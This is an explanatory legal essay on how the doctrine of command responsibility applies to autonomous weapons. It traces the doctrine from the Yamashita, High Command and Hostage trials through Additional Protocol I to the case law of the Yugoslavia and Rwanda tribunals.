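# Command responsibility and the accountability gap for autonomous weapons

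## Autonomous weapons, war crimes and who can be punished for them

Command responsibility is a doctrine of international criminal law that makes military superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by the people under their command. Courts have developed it since 1945 in cases about human soldiers. Autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, raise a problem for the doctrine. When such a weapon kills civilians unlawfully, a court cannot try the weapon, so it must ask which person is guilty. The candidates include the commander who deployed it, the operator who activated it, the engineers who wrote its software and the officials who approved it for service. Each may be able to show that they did not choose the victims or know that the weapon would attack them.

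### What makes a weapon autonomous

The nearest thing to an official definition comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). States have added five protocols on particular weapons to this framework treaty, and its parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which has met on autonomous weapons since 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives its history.

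The GGE on LAWS's running draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. To identify is to recognise something as a possible target, to select is to pick it for attack, and to engage is to use force against it. States were still disputing the wording in 2026, but the functions are familiar from the legal literature. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses almost the same list but omits the word "lethal" because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it.

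A weapon can still fit the GGE's description if a person set its target parameters beforehand. Bo and colleagues hold that a weapon with a supervisor who can override it is still autonomous if it can run through the whole sequence without human input. Autonomous weapons can also be simple. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako counts mines among the oldest autonomous weapons, although a mine has only a pressure or magnetic trigger.

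A remotely piloted drone may fly itself for hours, but a human operator authorises the strike. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves a person to decide on the attack. Some weapons are hard to place in any one of these classes. Mako cites the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, loitering munitions that circle over an area and use AI to detect and engage targets once preset conditions occur.

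The distinction matters for criminal law because the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Its designers and users give it a target profile, a general description that its sensors can match, such as the shape or heat of a certain vehicle. Something in the surroundings then triggers the attack. Other people will also have made part of the decision months earlier, when they wrote the profile or tested the software.

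### The rules on attacks, and which breaches are crimes

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules apply to every attack. Their main written source is *Additional Protocol I* of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The central rules are also customary law, so they bind states that have not joined the treaty.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. The Protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include firing without aiming at a specific military objective and using a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

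Even when the target is lawful, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is based on what could be expected before the attack, so even a large number of civilian deaths does not by itself prove a breach, and an attack that by luck kills nobody may still have been unlawful.

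The rule on precautions requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians. They must verify targets, choose less harmful means where feasible, and call off an attack when circumstances change. This last duty is hard to fulfil when nobody is watching the weapon. Mako believes a fully autonomous system may never respond as well as a person when civilians arrive unexpectedly.

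A state is responsible for breaches of these rules, but a person can go to prison only for serious violations that international law also treats as crimes. The difference is largest for precautions. Bo and colleagues point out that no war crime provision covers a failure to take them. A commander who never checks the target has broken IHL but may not have committed a war crime. A prosecutor could still offer the omission as evidence of intent to hit civilians.

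The proportionality rule is also narrower in criminal law than in IHL. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to launch an attack in the *knowledge* that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. IHL forbids attacks that *may be expected* to cause excessive harm, so an attacker who should have expected the harm but did not know of it breaks the rule without committing the crime. The Statute also lists this crime only for international armed conflicts. For civil wars, it lists intentionally attacking civilians but not launching disproportionate attacks.

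The law is least clear on indiscriminate attacks, which neither treaty makes a separate war crime. Bo and colleagues regard this as a particular difficulty for autonomous weapons, whose use may raise the risk of misidentifying a target.

### What a conviction needs

A prosecutor has to prove conduct by a human being, a state of mind and, for some crimes, a link between the conduct and a harmful result.

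Conduct is fairly simple to establish when someone launches the weapon, but harder when someone fails to stop it. If an operator sees an autonomous weapon turning towards a school and does not press the abort button, it is unsettled whether that inaction counts as committing a war crime. The states that drafted the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one.

Whether an unlawful attack must cause harm to be a war crime depends on the treaty. Under Additional Protocol I, it must cause civilian death or injury. Under the Rome Statute, directing an attack against civilians is a crime even if everyone survives. Causation may be difficult to prove with an autonomous weapon, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct how its software arrived at a target, but a prosecutor under the Rome Statute does not have to prove that the attack caused death or injury.

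Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns the accused's state of mind, or the mental element (*mens rea*) in legal terms. For example, a commander might send an autonomous drone to attack the vehicles on a road, all of which turn out to be refugees' cars. The commander's possible mental states appear below, from the gravest to the least grave. *Dolus eventualis* is a category from continental European law with no exact English equivalent.

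| Mental state | Attitude to the result | The commander on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants it | Launches the drone in order to kill the refugees |
| Indirect intent | Does not aim at it, but is practically certain of it | Wants the road closed, and knows that every car on it carries refugees |
| *Dolus eventualis* | Foresees that it is likely and accepts it | Thinks the cars are probably refugees' and is content to hit them |
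| Recklessness | Foresees the risk and takes it without justification | Sees a real chance that they are refugees, hopes not, and launches without checking |
| Negligence | Misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Takes the cars for army trucks, with a report of the refugee column unopened on the desk |

Both kinds of intent are enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. Below them the treaties part ways. Additional Protocol I punishes attacks committed "wilfully". The International Committee of the Red Cross reads that word to include recklessness, which it describes as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it, and international tribunals have also included recklessness. (On the definitions in the table, the Red Cross is describing something closer to *dolus eventualis*. The two terms blur in much of the literature.)

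The ICC's default standard of intent is stricter than the Protocol's. Under Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, in Public.Law's online edition, a person intends a consequence if he or she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that recklessness does not meet this standard, and they disagree about whether *dolus eventualis* does. A commander who foresaw that an autonomous weapon might strike indiscriminately, and launched it anyway, could be guilty under the Protocol but not at the ICC.

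Negligence is not enough under either treaty. Under national law, some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, and in others a careless attack may lead to disciplinary measures. If the harm was unforeseeable, there was no negligence. It is uncertain how often autonomous weapons will cause unforeseeable harm. Some engineers and lawyers expect accidents in any complex and tightly connected system, while others think testing could reveal many of the failures in advance.

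### Three kinds of responsibility

A person is directly responsible for a crime that he or she commits, orders or assists. A commander who deliberately launches a drone at refugees is clearly responsible, even if the drone is autonomous. An engineer who knowingly builds the attack into the drone's software could be liable for assisting.

In outline, command responsibility applies to a superior who had effective control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. If a drone operator deliberately attacks civilians and the commanding officer does nothing about it, the doctrine applies as it would to a rifleman's commander. It is harder to apply when no operator has committed a crime, because current criminal law does not treat a machine as an offender, and it is doubtful that a machine can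 be anyone's subordinate.

A state is responsible, though not criminally, for breaches of its international obligations by people whose conduct counts as its own, above all its armed forces. The general rules of state responsibility require no guilty mind unless the particular obligation does. They also cover much more than war crimes, including failures to take precautions and work done long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, for instance, obliges a state to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful. A state is not normally responsible for a private software company's mistakes, but it would still be responsible for skipping that review.

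Mako doubts that holding the state responsible will achieve much, because it is difficult to attribute a machine's unpredictable acts to a state. Attribution seems to be the easier question, since the soldiers who deploy the weapon are agents of the state whatever the machine then does, and Bo and colleagues treat it as uncontested that state responsibility applies. It is harder to establish whether an unintended strike breached IHL in the first place. Mako is more convincing on the obstacles victims face when they bring claims, which often include state immunity and classified evidence. Holding either the state or the individual responsible does not clear the other. Under Article 25(4) in the Public.Law edition, nothing in the Statute on individual guilt affects the responsibility of states.

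### The accountability gap

In the strict sense, an accountability gap exists when an autonomous weapon causes a result that would be a war crime if a person had intended it, but no one meets the conditions for criminal liability. Writers often use the phrase more loosely. Mako extends it to state liability and compensation for victims, and discusses secret evidence under the same heading.

The strict sense distinguishes two situations that look the same to the victims' families. If the commander knew that the cars carried refugees, but prosecutors lacked the evidence or the will to bring a case, the commander was guilty under existing law and the failure was in enforcing it. Better investigation might fix that, and autonomous weapons could even help, since they can keep digital logs of what their operators did. But if the commander, the operator and the engineers all had good reason to believe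 that the drone would recognise civilian cars, even a perfect investigation would find no one to prosecute.

It is debatable whether this second case is a defect in the law. Ordinary shells also go astray, and nobody expects a war crimes trial when the gunner took proper care. The GGE on LAWS draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which rules out blaming the drone but does not mean that a human is guilty.

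The more troubling case is the commander who left the report unopened. That commander is to blame, but negligence is not enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. Some national laws on negligent killing might apply, but lawful combatants are immune from prosecution for acts of violence that comply with IHL. Command responsibility attracts attention here because some versions of it cover superiors who should have known of a crime but did not.

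## The trials of generals after the Second World War, 1945–1977

The best-known conviction of a commander who may not have known of his troops' crimes is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita. He led Japan's Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines from 9 October 1944 until he surrendered in September 1945, and a United States military commission tried him in Manila that autumn. His trial was separate from those at Nuremberg and from the international trial of Japanese leaders in Tokyo, which opened after his death. Five American generals judged him under rules that General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters had issued, and the prosecutor told them that they were "an executive body, and not a judicial body".

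### The trial in Manila

Yamashita's defence hardly contested that the crimes took place. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), a law report published by the Allies' United Nations War Crimes Commission, describes how Japanese troops murdered, raped and tortured civilians across the Philippines, starved prisoners, and burned hospitals and churches. The prosecution said the troops massacred more than 25,000 people in Batangas province alone.

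The prosecution charged Yamashita with having "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander to control" his troops, thereby permitting their crimes. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the crimes or known of them. His lawyers argued that the prosecution was accusing him only of having been the commander of the Japanese forces, and they asked the commission to dismiss the case, but it refused.

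Prosecutors tried to show that Yamashita gave orders, but this evidence was poor. Two Filipino collaborators testified that Yamashita had told the pro-Japanese general Artemio Ricarte of an order to kill the population and destroy Manila. One of them said that Ricarte's grandson had interpreted such a conversation, but the grandson denied it. Yamashita's own chief legal officer gave more damaging testimony. He said he had suggested leaving the punishment of suspected guerrillas to military tribunal officers and the military police because there was no time for trials. He recalled that Yamashita "just nodded". About 600 people were then put to death after only an investigation by two officers. Yamashita denied that the conversation took place.

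The defence had a serious argument that Yamashita had limited control over the troops. It said that he at first commanded only 120,000 of the roughly 300,000 Japanese troops on Luzon, the main island. It blamed the Manila massacres on naval troops who came under his tactical command in early January 1945, which meant he could order them to advance or retreat but could not discipline them or replace their officers. He was also 150 miles away and had ordered the evacuation of the city. His chief of staff weakened this defence by conceding that an officer in command of another service's troops had the authority and the duty to restrain them from wrongful acts. The argument about the navy also did not cover the military police or the prison camps, which Yamashita admitted were under him.

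He said he had not known of the crimes because the Americans attacked nine days after he took up his post and his communications, poor from the start, gradually failed. The prosecutor replied that reports of guerrilla activity in Batangas had still reached him, and that some of the killing took place close to his headquarters. The prosecutor argued that crimes on that scale must have come to his notice unless he "took affirmative action not to know".

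The prosecutor also made an argument that did not depend on whether the general knew of the crimes. He told the commission that, under the general law of civilised nations, anyone who controls a "dangerous instrumentality" must take proper care to protect other people from it. He wanted the commission to apply that rule to a general and his army, although it would fit a weapon more literally.

The commission convicted Yamashita on 7 December 1945, after hearing 286 witnesses, and sentenced him to hang. It said it was "absurd" to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but held that he may be criminally liable where such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt "to discover and control" them. It concluded that Yamashita's troops had committed atrocities throughout the Philippines, often under the methodical supervision of officers, and that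 he had failed to provide the effective control that the circumstances required. It did not find that he knew of the crimes or identify the steps he could have taken with the means he had. Five of his lawyers, asking for clemency, protested that the failure of control described by the commission was ordinary negligence at worst.

### The Supreme Court and the two dissents

Yamashita's lawyers petitioned the US Supreme Court for habeas corpus, the remedy for unlawful detention. On 4 February 1946 the Court ruled against him by six votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *In re YAMASHITA (1946)*. The ninth justice, Robert Jackson, was then the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg and took no part.

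Chief Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the majority, held that the commission was lawful and that the charge described a real offence. He wrote that the law of war required a commander to take whatever measures were within his power and "appropriate in the circumstances" to protect prisoners and civilians. He drew this duty from treaties, including the Hague rule that a lawful fighting force must have a commander responsible for his subordinates. Stone expressly declined to weigh the evidence or to decide whether Yamashita had done enough. The Court therefore endorsed a duty to act without ruling on how much a commander must know before he can be guilty of neglecting it.

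Justice Frank Murphy objected that nobody had charged Yamashita with taking part in the atrocities, ordering them or even knowing about them, and he found no precedent for convicting a general without any such allegation. He wrote that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and organisation, and that the United States was now condemning him for losing control. The problem would have been entirely different, he wrote, if there had been "some element of knowledge or direct connection with the atrocities".

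Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote mainly about the fairness of the trial. The original bill of particulars listed 64 sets of crimes, and the prosecution added 59 more on the day the hearings began. The commission refused the defence two weeks to prepare for them. It also reversed an earlier ruling and accepted uncorroborated affidavits, so the defence could not cross-examine the people who had sworn them. Rutledge also complained that the proceedings never settled whether the offence was knowingly failing to restrain the troops or negligently failing to discover what they were doing.

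The US Army hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

### What "the Yamashita standard" means

Rutledge's complaint explains why lawyers still disagree about the case. Some, following Murphy, read it as strict liability, meaning that Yamashita was executed because he was in command, without proof of any fault. Others read it as holding that the crimes were so many and so notorious that the commission could infer he knew about them.

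Captain A. Frank Reel, one of the defence lawyers, wrote a book attacking the trial. Before it was published, Courtney Whitney, a US Army general, wrote a memorandum to refute it, *The Case of General Yamashita* (1949). Whitney objected, among other things, to how Reel used the dissents.

Strict liability is hard to reconcile with what the commission wrote. It would have made Yamashita answerable for a murder committed by a single soldier, a result the commission called absurd. The commission also listed the tactical situation and the quality of his staff and troops among its principal considerations, and these would be irrelevant if command alone were enough to convict. But Murphy's objection does not depend on whether the standard is called strict liability. A commission can list the right factors and still demand the impossible of a general whose army is collapsing. This commission made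 no findings on what Yamashita could have done, so nobody can check whether it demanded the impossible of him.

Inferred knowledge fits the prosecution's main argument better than the verdict, because the commission never explicitly drew the inference. The phrase "discover and control" suggests a third reading, that the crime was negligence because Yamashita should have found out. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* leaves both possibilities open. It calls it inescapable that he "either knew or had the means of knowing", and adds that courts may sometimes have treated the means of knowledge as knowledge itself. It also describes the law as unsettled, especially on whether a commander has a duty to look for crimes that nobody has reported.

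Other trials of the period gave that duty limited support. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Field Marshal Erhard Milch of responsibility for lethal experiments on prisoners at Dachau. He had the authority to stop the air force's part in them, but the judges were not satisfied that he knew what the experiments involved, and they did not suggest that he should have asked. The tribunal that tried Karl Brandt, Hitler's plenipotentiary for health, was stricter. Brandt had attended a meeting in May 1943 at which doctors reported deliberately infecting 75 people, three of whom died. He neither objected nor inquired further. Unlike Milch, he had already heard enough to put him on notice, and the judges held that he had a duty to investigate. They found that the slightest investigation would have revealed further experiments on people who had not consented.

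### The High Command case

After the main international trial of Nazi leaders ended in 1946, the United States held twelve more trials at Nuremberg before panels of American judges. The judges applied Control Council Law No. 10, a war crimes statute that the four occupying powers had enacted for Germany. In two of the trials, they ruled in detail on what generals must know and do.

The later of these trials, the High Command case, was against Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and thirteen other senior officers. It took 233 sessions, according to Harvard Law School's *NMT Case 12*. One defendant killed himself in prison. US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *High Command Trial* (1948) is the judgment on the remaining thirteen, and the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reproduces the passages on command.

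The judges reasoned that modern armies are so large that a high commander cannot follow every operation and may assume that responsible subordinates will carry out their tasks legally. They pointed out that the President of the United States is commander-in-chief of its forces but does not become a criminal whenever a soldier commits a crime. Rank alone was therefore not enough to convict a commander. The prosecution had to prove "a personal dereliction", either by tracing the criminal act directly to him or by showing that his failure to supervise was criminal negligence. Neglect met that standard only if it showed "a wanton, immoral disregard of the action of his subordinates amounting to acquiescence".

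The word "negligence" is misleading here, because someone who acquiesces in crimes at least suspects that they are happening and lets them go on, which is closer to recklessness. The judges confirmed this when they held that a general governing occupied territory was liable only if he knew of the offences and acquiesced in them, took part in them or criminally neglected to interfere.

The judges were also reluctant to infer knowledge from the scale of the crimes. Behind the German front in the east, the Einsatzgruppen, mobile units of the security police and the SS intelligence service, murdered enormous numbers of civilians. Prosecutors argued that the generals in command of those areas must have known. The judges accepted that many people did know, including soldiers who had joined in. But headquarters were often far from the killing, the same units did legitimate police work against guerrillas,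 and there had been efforts to hide the murders from the army. So the judges refused to presume that the generals knew. They required evidence that each defendant knew of the murders and of when he learned of them, because he could not have acquiesced in them before then.

The judges had to reconcile this with Yamashita's conviction, which the prosecution had cited. They respected the Supreme Court's ruling but did not consider it binding, and they distinguished it on the facts. Yamashita's own troops had committed the crimes, and neither his superiors nor his government appeared to have restricted his authority. In the German case, higher military and state authorities had initiated most of the crimes. The judges did not accept this as a complete excuse. A state could limit a general's powers in occupied territory, but he kept some responsibility for the people there while his army held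 it. The defendants also denied having seen any order that removed the Einsatzgruppen from their authority, so they could not claim that they had lacked the power to act.

Citizendium's *High Command Case (NMT)* lists two acquittals and eleven convictions, with sentences from three years to life. Von Leeb received three years for passing down to his units the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order, which allowed troops to shoot suspected civilians without trial. Passing on an order is closer to direct responsibility than to a failure of supervision, so his case did not test the threshold for neglect that lawyers now cite from the judgment.

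### The Hostage case

Eight months earlier, in February 1948, another American tribunal had been stricter with commanders who said they had not known of crimes. The chief defendant was Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who commanded German forces in south-eastern Europe for several months in 1941. To suppress resistance there, German troops shot up to 100 civilians and prisoners in reprisal for each German soldier killed. List argued that he had not known of many of the shootings. Some of the reports had reached his headquarters while he was away.

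The tribunal rejected the excuse of ignorance. It reasoned that subordinates send reports to a headquarters for the commanding general's use, so he will not ordinarily be allowed to deny knowing what they contain. Failing to read them is a breach of duty, which he cannot use as a defence. If a report is plainly inadequate, he must ask for a fuller one. However, a general was not answerable for an order that someone else gave in his absence if it went beyond his own policy. He still had to cancel the order if there was time, and otherwise to prevent another like it.

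List received repeated reports of unlawful killings but did not stop them or take adequate steps to prevent more. The tribunal sentenced him to life imprisonment.

This rule treats a commander as knowing information that has already reached him, but does not require him to know everything. These judges would have little sympathy for the commander who left a report unopened before launching a drone at a road full of refugees. His case differs from List's, however, because the unopened report warned of civilians on the road, while List's reports described crimes that his troops had already committed.

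### The three standards compared

| Case | What must the commander have known? | What failure is criminal? |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita (1945) | The commission made no finding that he knew. It was enough that the crimes were widespread and that he made no effective attempt to discover them | Not providing the control over his troops that the circumstances required |
| High Command (1948) | The crimes themselves, with proof for each defendant and no presumption from their scale | A personal dereliction: an act traceable to him, or neglect so wanton that it amounts to acquiescence |
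| Hostage (1948) | Whatever the reports at his headquarters contained, read or unread, and whatever he would have learned by following up a plainly inadequate one | Not stopping the crimes, or not taking adequate steps to prevent more |

Suppose a patrol shoots a family and its lieutenant reports the killing truthfully, but the general never reads the report and the patrol does the same thing a week later. Under the reasoning in List's case, the general counts as knowing about the first shooting and is guilty of failing to prevent the second. Under the High Command test, a prosecutor would have to show that he left his reports unread out of something like indifference to what his men were doing. The Manila commission's rule in Yamashita's case might not cover him, since two shootings are hardly a widespread pattern. If the lieutenant had reported nothing, the general would probably escape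 conviction under all three rules. The Yamashita rule is the most severe of them only when the crimes are so extensive that any serious effort at supervision would have uncovered them.

American military law later drew on more than one of these rules. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare made a commander responsible for his troops' war crimes if he knew or should have known of them, "through reports received by him or through other means". Yet when a US court-martial tried Captain Ernest Medina in 1971 over his company's massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, the judge instructed the panel that it could convict only if he had actual knowledge. The panel acquitted him. Critics have pointed out that no such instruction was given at Yamashita's trial.

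### Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I

States first put the doctrine into a treaty in 1977, in two articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 87 requires states to make their commanders prevent breaches of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, suppress them where necessary and report them to the competent authorities. This duty covers members of the armed forces under their command and "other persons under their control". Commanders must also make sure, as far as their level of responsibility requires, that their troops know the rules. A commander who is "aware" that subordinates are going to commit or have committed a breach must act to prevent it and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

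Under Article 86(2), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they knew that the subordinate was committing or was going to commit it and failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. The same applies if they did not know but had "information which should have enabled them to conclude" as much in the circumstances at the time.

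The knowledge condition is essentially the Hostage standard. Broader wording had been proposed. The Red Cross's draft covered superiors who "should have known", and an American amendment covered those who "should reasonably have known". Either phrase could have made a commander liable if he had received no warning but would have discovered the crimes by looking. The conference chose wording that requires the superior to have had some information available. It did not limit liability to actual knowledge or adopt the High Command test of wanton disregard. The second condition, which concerns measures "within their power", is close to the duty that Stone described in 1946.

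The article's phrase "penal or disciplinary" allows that some failures may deserve a reprimand rather than a prison sentence, but the article does not separate the two. The English and French versions, which are equally authentic, also differ slightly. The English refers to information that *should have enabled* superiors to reach the conclusion, and the French to information *enabling* them to reach it. Neither version specifies how much a warning must reveal, or whether it counts if it reached the headquarters but not the commander. The Yugoslavia tribunal had to answer those questions in the 1990s, when it interpreted "had reason to know" in its own statute.

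## The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals define the doctrine, 1993–2008

In 1993 the UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to prosecute serious violations of IHL committed there since 1991, a mandate William Fenrick quotes in *The Development of the Law of Armed Conflict*. A year later the Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR). The two tribunals had separate trial judges but shared appeal judges, so an appeal ruling in one usually settled the law for both.

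Under Article 7(3) of the ICTY's statute, a subordinate's crime "does not relieve his superior of criminal responsibility" if the superior "knew or had reason to know" that the subordinate was about to commit it or had done so, and "failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent it or to punish the perpetrators. Article 6(3) of the ICTR's statute is identical, as the appeal judges remarked in a ruling reproduced in *Had reason to know standard*, a collection of extracts published by the tribunals' successor body, the IRMCT. This wording establishes when a superior has no excuse, but does not specify what offence he has committed.

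The judges could punish only conduct that was already criminal under customary law when it took place. They therefore repeatedly examined the trials of Yamashita, List and von Leeb. Where those trials conflicted, the judges usually resolved the conflict in favor of the accused.

### The three elements

The leading case is named after Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serbs in 1992. Prosecutors charged four men over atrocities there, and in November 1998 the trial judges convicted three and acquitted the fourth, according to Crimes of War. The judges divided the test in Article 7(3) into three elements that prosecutors had to prove: that the accused was the superior of the person who committed the crime, that he knew or had reason to know of the crime, and that he failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

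### Effective control

The relationship of superior and subordinate depends on effective control, which the ICTY (2001) defined in its Čelebići appeal judgment as a "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct", however the superior exercises it. The trial judges had written "prevent *and* punish". The word "or" matters for an officer who is too far away to stop a crime but could have the offender arrested the next day. He need not hold the power to punish himself. The appeal judges cited a ruling in another case that a commander's material ability may consist of reporting offenders to the authorities who can act against them.

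Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, objected that nobody had produced a document appointing him. The judges looked at what he had done, which included deciding which detainees to hold and which to release, arranging transfers, letting prisoners go and controlling the guards. A co-defendant had told the detainees that Mucić was the commander. His lawyers had argued that discipline was far better when he was present and that offenders tried to hide their crimes from him. On appeal, he complained that the trial judges had treated his acts of compassion as proof of command. The appeal judges answered that the acts might well be compassionate but still showed what powers he had.

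The judges acquitted Zejnil Delalić, finding that he had dealings with the camp but no control over it. Prosecutors said he had acted for the local war presidency, the supreme command in Sarajevo and the commission that investigated the prisoners. They also tried to introduce a release form with his signature, but he had signed it on the commission's behalf. Failing that, they argued that "substantial influence" over the perpetrators should be enough to hold him responsible.

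The appeal judges found no consistent rule of this kind in the post-war cases. The Tokyo tribunal had convicted Akira Muto, Yamashita's chief of staff, after finding that he was in a position to influence policy. In the High Command case, however, the judges had held that a chief of staff has no command authority and can only bring crimes to his general's attention. The ICTY refused to base criminal liability on conflicting precedents and upheld Delalić's acquittal.

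A court may still presume that an officer with formal authority has effective control until someone proves otherwise, while a person without formal authority must have substantially similar powers in fact. In the appeal of Naser Orić, a wartime commander in Srebrenica, the ICTY (2008) held that a superior can exercise this control through any number of intermediaries. Control is harder to prove when the superior is further removed from the subordinates who committed the crime.

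The case against Sefer Halilović, chief of the Supreme Command Staff of the Bosnian army, failed because prosecutors did not prove that he had effective control over the perpetrators, although they made detailed allegations about his knowledge. The indictment, as summarised in the trial judgment (ICTY, 2005), alleged that soldiers killed 33 Bosnian Croat civilians in the village of Grabovica on 8 and 9 September 1993, and 29 more and a prisoner of war in Uzdol a few days later. Prosecutors alleged that Halilović commanded the operation and knew that two of the brigades had "notorious reputations". They also alleged that he was present when a colleague suggested that soldiers throw uncooperative villagers into the river, and that he voiced disapproval but did nothing to stop the soldiers from acting on the remark.

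The trial judges acquitted Halilović because they did not find it proved that he commanded the operation or had effective control over the killers. He had gone to the area as head of an inspection team. The appeal judges upheld the acquittal in 2007. In a commentary abstracted in International Law Reporter's *Halilović on Appeal* (2007), Harmen van der Wilt notes how hard it is to decide when a de facto commander like Halilović has a hierarchical relationship with the troops. A general may have great influence over soldiers and still lack the legal or practical means to discipline them.

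### Mayors, prefects and a factory director

Many of the Rwandan defendants, including Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of a rural commune, had never commanded soldiers. In September 1998 Akayesu's trial judges called the doctrine's application to civilians contentious and preferred to examine case by case what power the accused really had. They found that he was the superior of the militiamen at his communal office, but the indictment had not alleged this, so they convicted him for his direct part in the crimes and not as a superior.

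The January 2000 judgment against Alfred Musema extended the doctrine further beyond the military. Musema directed a tea factory whose employees joined in massacres of Tutsi refugees. The trial judges found that he had both legal authority and actual control over these employees because he could appoint and dismiss them. He could have threatened to dismiss the killers, or tried to stop them from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms. The judges convicted him of genocide both for his own acts and as the employees' superior. They did not find that he controlled the villagers and gendarmes who had taken part in the same attacks.

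Dismissal from a tea factory is a weak punishment for murder, and the threat of it may not have stopped anyone in 1994. The judges asked whether Musema had powers over the workers that he could have used, and did not require proof that the threat would have worked. That test is easier for prosecutors to meet than the phrase "effective control" suggests.

Another ICTR trial chamber had gone further in 1999 when it convicted Clément Kayishema, the prefect of Kibuye. It held that powers of influence could make someone a superior, citing the Čelebići trial judgment. The ICTY appeal judges gave this statement no weight because the Rwandan chamber had misread that judgment. The sentence it quoted described the Tokyo tribunal's approach to Muto, which the Čelebići trial judges had not adopted. They had held that a civilian is a superior only if his control resembles a military commander's. The appeal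 judges agreed, but left open whether the other elements are the same for civilians as for officers.

### "Had reason to know"

The Čelebići trial judges held that a superior has reason to know of crimes if he has information that at least puts him on notice of the risk and shows that he should investigate further. Prosecutors appealed against this definition because it would matter in later cases. They wanted it also to cover a superior who lacked such information because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it.

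The appeal judges refused, reasoning that the statute punishes a superior for failing to prevent or punish crimes and does not make failing to find out about them a separate offence. Convicting a commander whenever he had not kept himself informed would come close to strict liability or liability for negligence. A commander who never sets up a system for monitoring his troops may deserve military discipline, but that failure does not by itself make him liable for their crimes.

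The ICTY judges also examined the post-war trials that seemed to support a general duty to find out, and concluded that each of the accused had received some warning. List had received reports, and the German industrialist Hermann Röchling, convicted over the treatment of forced labourers, had inspected his works and could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms. In their view, Yamashita also had notice, because such widespread atrocities over so many months should have alerted him.

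The ICTY's reading of Yamashita's case is the weakest part of its argument, because the tribunal had to infer from the scale of the killing that he had notice, an inference the High Command judges had refused to make. The rejection of a "should have known" test in 1977 gave the appeal judges stronger support.

The judges refused to create a duty to search for crimes, but they set a low threshold for what counts as a warning. The information may be oral or written and need not describe any particular crime. A commander may have reason to know if he has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or that they were drinking before he sent them on a mission. The judges also quoted the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which lists the tactical situation and the troops' level of training as relevant information.

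The judges also held that a warning need only have been available to the commander; he need not have read it. A colonel whose office receives a complaint about a brutal platoon therefore has reason to know, even if he never reads the complaint. But if he has neglected to set up any reporting and no information arrives, he does not have reason to know.

Treating the colonel with the worse reporting system more leniently may seem perverse. The judges partly closed this loophole by allowing courts to presume knowledge where a superior had the means of finding out and deliberately refrained from using them. The presumption does not cover a superior who was merely idle.

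### Why the judges avoided the word "negligence"

Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia. The judges at his trial, which ended in March 2000, adopted much the same test that prosecutors were seeking in the Čelebići appeal. They accepted that a diligent commander who remains unaware of crimes is not at fault, but held that if he was unaware because he had been negligent in his duties, he had reason to know and his ignorance was no defence. The Čelebići appeal judgment rejected this view before Blaškić's own appeal was decided in 2004. The judges in his appeal held that the issue was settled and that the trial judges' interpretation "must be corrected accordingly", as the IRMCT extracts show.

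Trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal had also been using the language of negligence. In Akayesu's case they required proof of malicious intent, or at least of negligence so serious that it amounted to acquiescence, and the judges in Musema's case followed them. This standard is close to that of wanton disregard in the High Command case. In 2001 the judges who tried Ignace Bagilishema, another Rwandan mayor, acquitted him but went further on the law, treating criminal negligence as a "third basis of liability" alongside actual knowledge and reason to know.

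In 2002 the appeal judges upheld the acquittal but ruled that the third basis for liability, criminal negligence, was an error of law. As the trial judges had defined it, criminal negligence could not be the same test as "had reason to know", and the statute listed no such form of liability. The appeal judges said it would be unfair to convict someone on a basis that international law had not clearly defined. They thought it better that trial judges "do not describe superior responsibility in terms of negligence at all".

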